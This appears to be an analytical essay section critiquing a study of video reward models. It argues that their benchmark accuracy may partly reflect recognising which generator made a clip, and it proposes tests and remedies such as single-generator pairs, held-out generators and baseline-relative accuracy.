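To test whether VideoReward recognises generators, Li and colleagues compared each VBench-2.0 generator's win rate in human preferences with the win rate that VideoReward's scores imply.

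| Generator | People | VideoReward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 |
| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 |

They count Kling and CogVideo, but not the other two generators, as part of VideoReward's training data. VideoReward overrates those two and underrates the others, which they take as a sign that it learned a ranking of generators in training. They add that, with four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. With twelve, an equally perfect split would arise by chance about one time in 2,000.

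The evidence is weaker than that, because VideoReward's training data included no videos from CogVideo and none from the version of Kling in VBench-2.0, only from other versions. That leaves one generator related to the training data, which VideoReward overrates, and three unrelated ones, of which it overrates one and underrates two.

Random errors could explain the two largest differences. A judge that makes many random mistakes pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it would underrate a strong generator such as Sora and overrate a weak one such as CogVideo without recognising either. Random errors can't explain the results for Kling and HunyuanVideo, whose win rates moved away from 50%, but those differences are only about 6 points.

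The win rates also suggest that the baseline would be less accurate on a larger set of VBench-2.0 pairs. Its 78.2% accuracy is for 2,494 decided pairs, but the win rates seem to come from a set of 11,029, on which VideoReward is 56.3% accurate. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the four generators' strengths, these win rates imply a baseline accuracy of about 67% on the larger set. VideoReward would then trail the baseline by about 11 points on that set, compared with 28 on the smaller one.

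Reward models for text seem to have a similar bias. *CHARM* (2025) compared language models' average reward scores on 805 questions with their ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Models that people rated higher generally got higher scores, but the reward models scored some language models much higher than the votes justified.

### Does benchmark accuracy overstate judgment?

The argument that it does has four premises:

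1. Knowing which generators made a pair is enough to predict most human labels.
2. A reward model can recognise generators from their clips.
3. Reward models use this recognition to choose clips, in addition to whatever they detect about each clip's quality.
4. Recognition stops helping when both clips come from one generator, or when the generators are new and the model has no win rates to apply.

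If all four premises are true, a reward model's benchmark accuracy is higher than its ability to judge clips would produce alone. The baseline supports the first, and Kundu and colleagues' classifier makes the second likely. The fourth is certain for pairs from one generator but less certain for new generators, because a new version may look like an old one and have a similar win rate.

The third premise is the hardest to establish because better generators make better clips. Kling 1.5 often wins on VideoGen-RewardBench, and a perfect judge that knew nothing about generators would favour it as often as people do. A reward model's agreement with the baseline therefore does not prove that it uses a shortcut.

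PickScore, for example, was trained only on images, so it can't have learned any video generator's win rate. It still matches the baseline on GenAI-Bench, so its scores must depend on something visible in the frames, such as sharpness or distorted shapes.

VideoReward's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on comparing different generators either. It averages 73.9% on the five types of IsoVRBench pair where both videos come from the same generator, and 72.1% on the three types where they come from different generators. However, none of those generators were in VideoReward's training data, so it had no learned win rates to use.

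Lian and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. VideoReward was about 17 points less accurate on physics and deformation for a developer's in-house clips than for clips from Wan, Veo 3 and Seedance. If one generator made all the in-house clips, this gap might show how much VideoReward relies on differences between generators. But it's unclear how many generators made them, and there was no such gap on text alignment.

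### How to separate recognition from judgment

One test is to calculate accuracy on upsets alone, meaning pairs where raters preferred the clip from the generator that usually loses. A model that only recognises generators would get them all wrong, but a good judge may also do badly, because upsets include many labelling errors. Suppose raters name the wrong clip in 10% of pairs. For generator X to win 85 of its 100 recorded comparisons with generator Z, it must have made the better clip in about 94. About 9 of the 15 upsets would then be labelling errors, and a perfect judge would agree with the label on only 6. A model's accuracy on upsets should therefore be compared with that of new human raters on the same pairs.

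A better test would compare score gaps across clip pairs from the same two generators, X and Y. Recognising the generators can't explain why the gap is larger in some of these pairs than in others. If X's lead in score tends to be larger when people preferred X's clip than when they preferred Y's, the model must be responding to the clips themselves. Researchers could take one pair where people preferred X's clip and one where they preferred Y's, and check whether X's lead was larger in the first. Guessing or recognition alone would be right 50% of the time. VideoGen-RewardBench already has the labels and generator names for this test.

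Researchers could also try to hide the generator by compressing the videos. Kundu and colleagues note that compression can obscure or destroy the traces that identify a generator. If heavy compression made a classifier much worse at naming generators but hardly changed which videos people preferred, a fall in a reward model's accuracy would suggest that the model had relied on those traces. The model might also have relied on fine detail that compression removed, so the result would need support from another test.

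### Remedies

Testing on pairs from one generator removes the advantage completely. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for text reward models, does this by using the same language model to write the better and worse answers in a pair. Single-generator pairs suit developers who want to train a generator, since the reward model will then compare clips from that generator alone. But two clips from one generator may be close in quality, so raters would probably call more ties and disagree more often. IsoVRBench avoids this by making one clip worse on purpose, but the resulting differences may not match those that arise naturally. Pairs from one generator also can't show whether a reward model ranks different generators correctly.

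*WorldReward* uses the same opening image, caption and camera path for both clips in a pair, which makes the comparison fairer. But one generator may still win most of the time, and a reward model could then gain accuracy by recognising which generator made each clip.

Researchers can also hold out whole generators, so that none of their clips appear in training and the model can't learn their win rates. A test pair rules out recognition only if both generators were held out, because the model could recognise one it had seen in training. If researchers held out four of 12 generators, only 6 of the 66 pairings would qualify.

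The split should also keep related versions together. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026), a study of detecting AI-generated video, trained detectors on clips from 10 generators and tested them on 29 held-out sets, some from VideoGen-RewardBench. It warns that a held-out set may still come from a generator in the same family as another in the study. A reward model trained on Kling 1.0 could similarly apply the rating it learned for that version to Kling 1.5. Even a strict split leaves real differences in quality between the held-out generators, so the baseline could remain high.

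The easiest remedy is to report each model's gain over the baseline, which needs no new clips or labels. In translation research, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) similarly includes "sentinel" metrics, which receive only part of the information needed to judge a translation, so a proper metric should beat them easily. The sentinel that used only the translation, without the source text, still ranked as high as 6th on one measure.

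Subtracting the baseline changes the measured fall in accuracy on newer generators. VideoReward is 3.3 points more accurate on VideoGen-RewardBench than on GenAI-Bench, but it is 4.2 points below the baseline on both. VisionReward's fall grows from 4.8 points to 8.1 because the baseline is higher on VideoGen-RewardBench. Accuracy relative to the baseline is still a poor measure of judgment, since a model that judges clips well can score below the baseline. The test of score gaps within a pairing would measure judgment more directly.

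### Reward models trained on constructed pairs

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the clue from the training data. They constructed pairs of clips with eight interventions, five of which use the same generator for both clips. IsoVRM-Q2 has the same base model as VideoReward but was trained only on the constructed pairs, without human preference labels.

IsoVRM-Q2 is less accurate than VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench (71.5% vs. 73.2%) but more accurate on the larger VBench-2.0 set (60.1% vs. 56.3%). This reversal would occur if recognising particular generators helped VideoReward on the first benchmark and hurt it on the second. But the models' training data differs in many other ways, so other explanations are possible.

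A further experiment suggests that recognising the generator adds little accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench. Li and colleagues trained a model without the three interventions that compare generators, so its training pairs contained no information about which generators are better. It was 69.6% accurate, only 3.6 points below VideoReward. A model can evidently come close to VideoReward's accuracy by judging the clips alone, although VideoReward may not work that way itself.

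IsoVRM-VR, which is VideoReward trained further on the constructed pairs, is 7.2 points more accurate than VideoReward on the larger VBench-2.0 set, but its win rates are further from people's, by 12.0 points on average compared with 9.9. Kling wins 81.2% of its comparisons under IsoVRM-VR, 16.6 points more than when people judge, and CogVideo wins only 9.7%, 18.4 points less. Exaggerating a correct ranking can raise accuracy, as always choosing X does in the example, so some of IsoVRM-VR's gain could come from favouring the stronger generators more consistently.

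### Video generators trained with these models

Li and colleagues trained three copies of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with these reward models. People then compared the copies' clips for 80 new prompts, judging each pair of copies three times per prompt, for 720 decisions in all. The IsoVRM-Q2 copy won most often (55.4% of its comparisons) and the VideoReward copy least often (43.3%).

In 240 direct comparisons, the IsoVRM-Q2 copy beat the VideoReward copy 56.2% of the time. If those decisions were all independent, two equally good generators would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. But the decisions cover only 80 pairs of clips, so they are not all independent and the evidence is weaker. The VideoReward copy won 208 of its 480 comparisons overall, which is stronger evidence that it was the worst of the three.

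Rater agreement was low, at 59%, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the choices within each round were consistent. Only 2.1% of sets of three choices formed a cycle, in which the first copy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. With random choices, 25% would. The low agreement therefore seems to come more from preferences that differed between rounds than from careless rating.

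The IsoVRM-Q2 copy also scores higher than the VideoReward copy on VBench-2.0's automatic evaluation, by 49.8 to 49.0. That lead depends on one of the 18 dimensions, consistency between camera views, where the IsoVRM-Q2 copy scores 70.3 and the VideoReward copy scores 33.4. Without that dimension, the VideoReward copy would lead by about 1.3 points.

IsoVRM-Q2 also had an advantage unrelated to generator recognition. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator in this experiment, made the worse clip in two of IsoVRM-Q2's eight types of training pair, so the reward model had already learned from that generator's typical flaws. VideoReward's training data contained no Wan clips. Repeating the experiment with a generator new to both reward models would show how much of the difference came from this familiarity.
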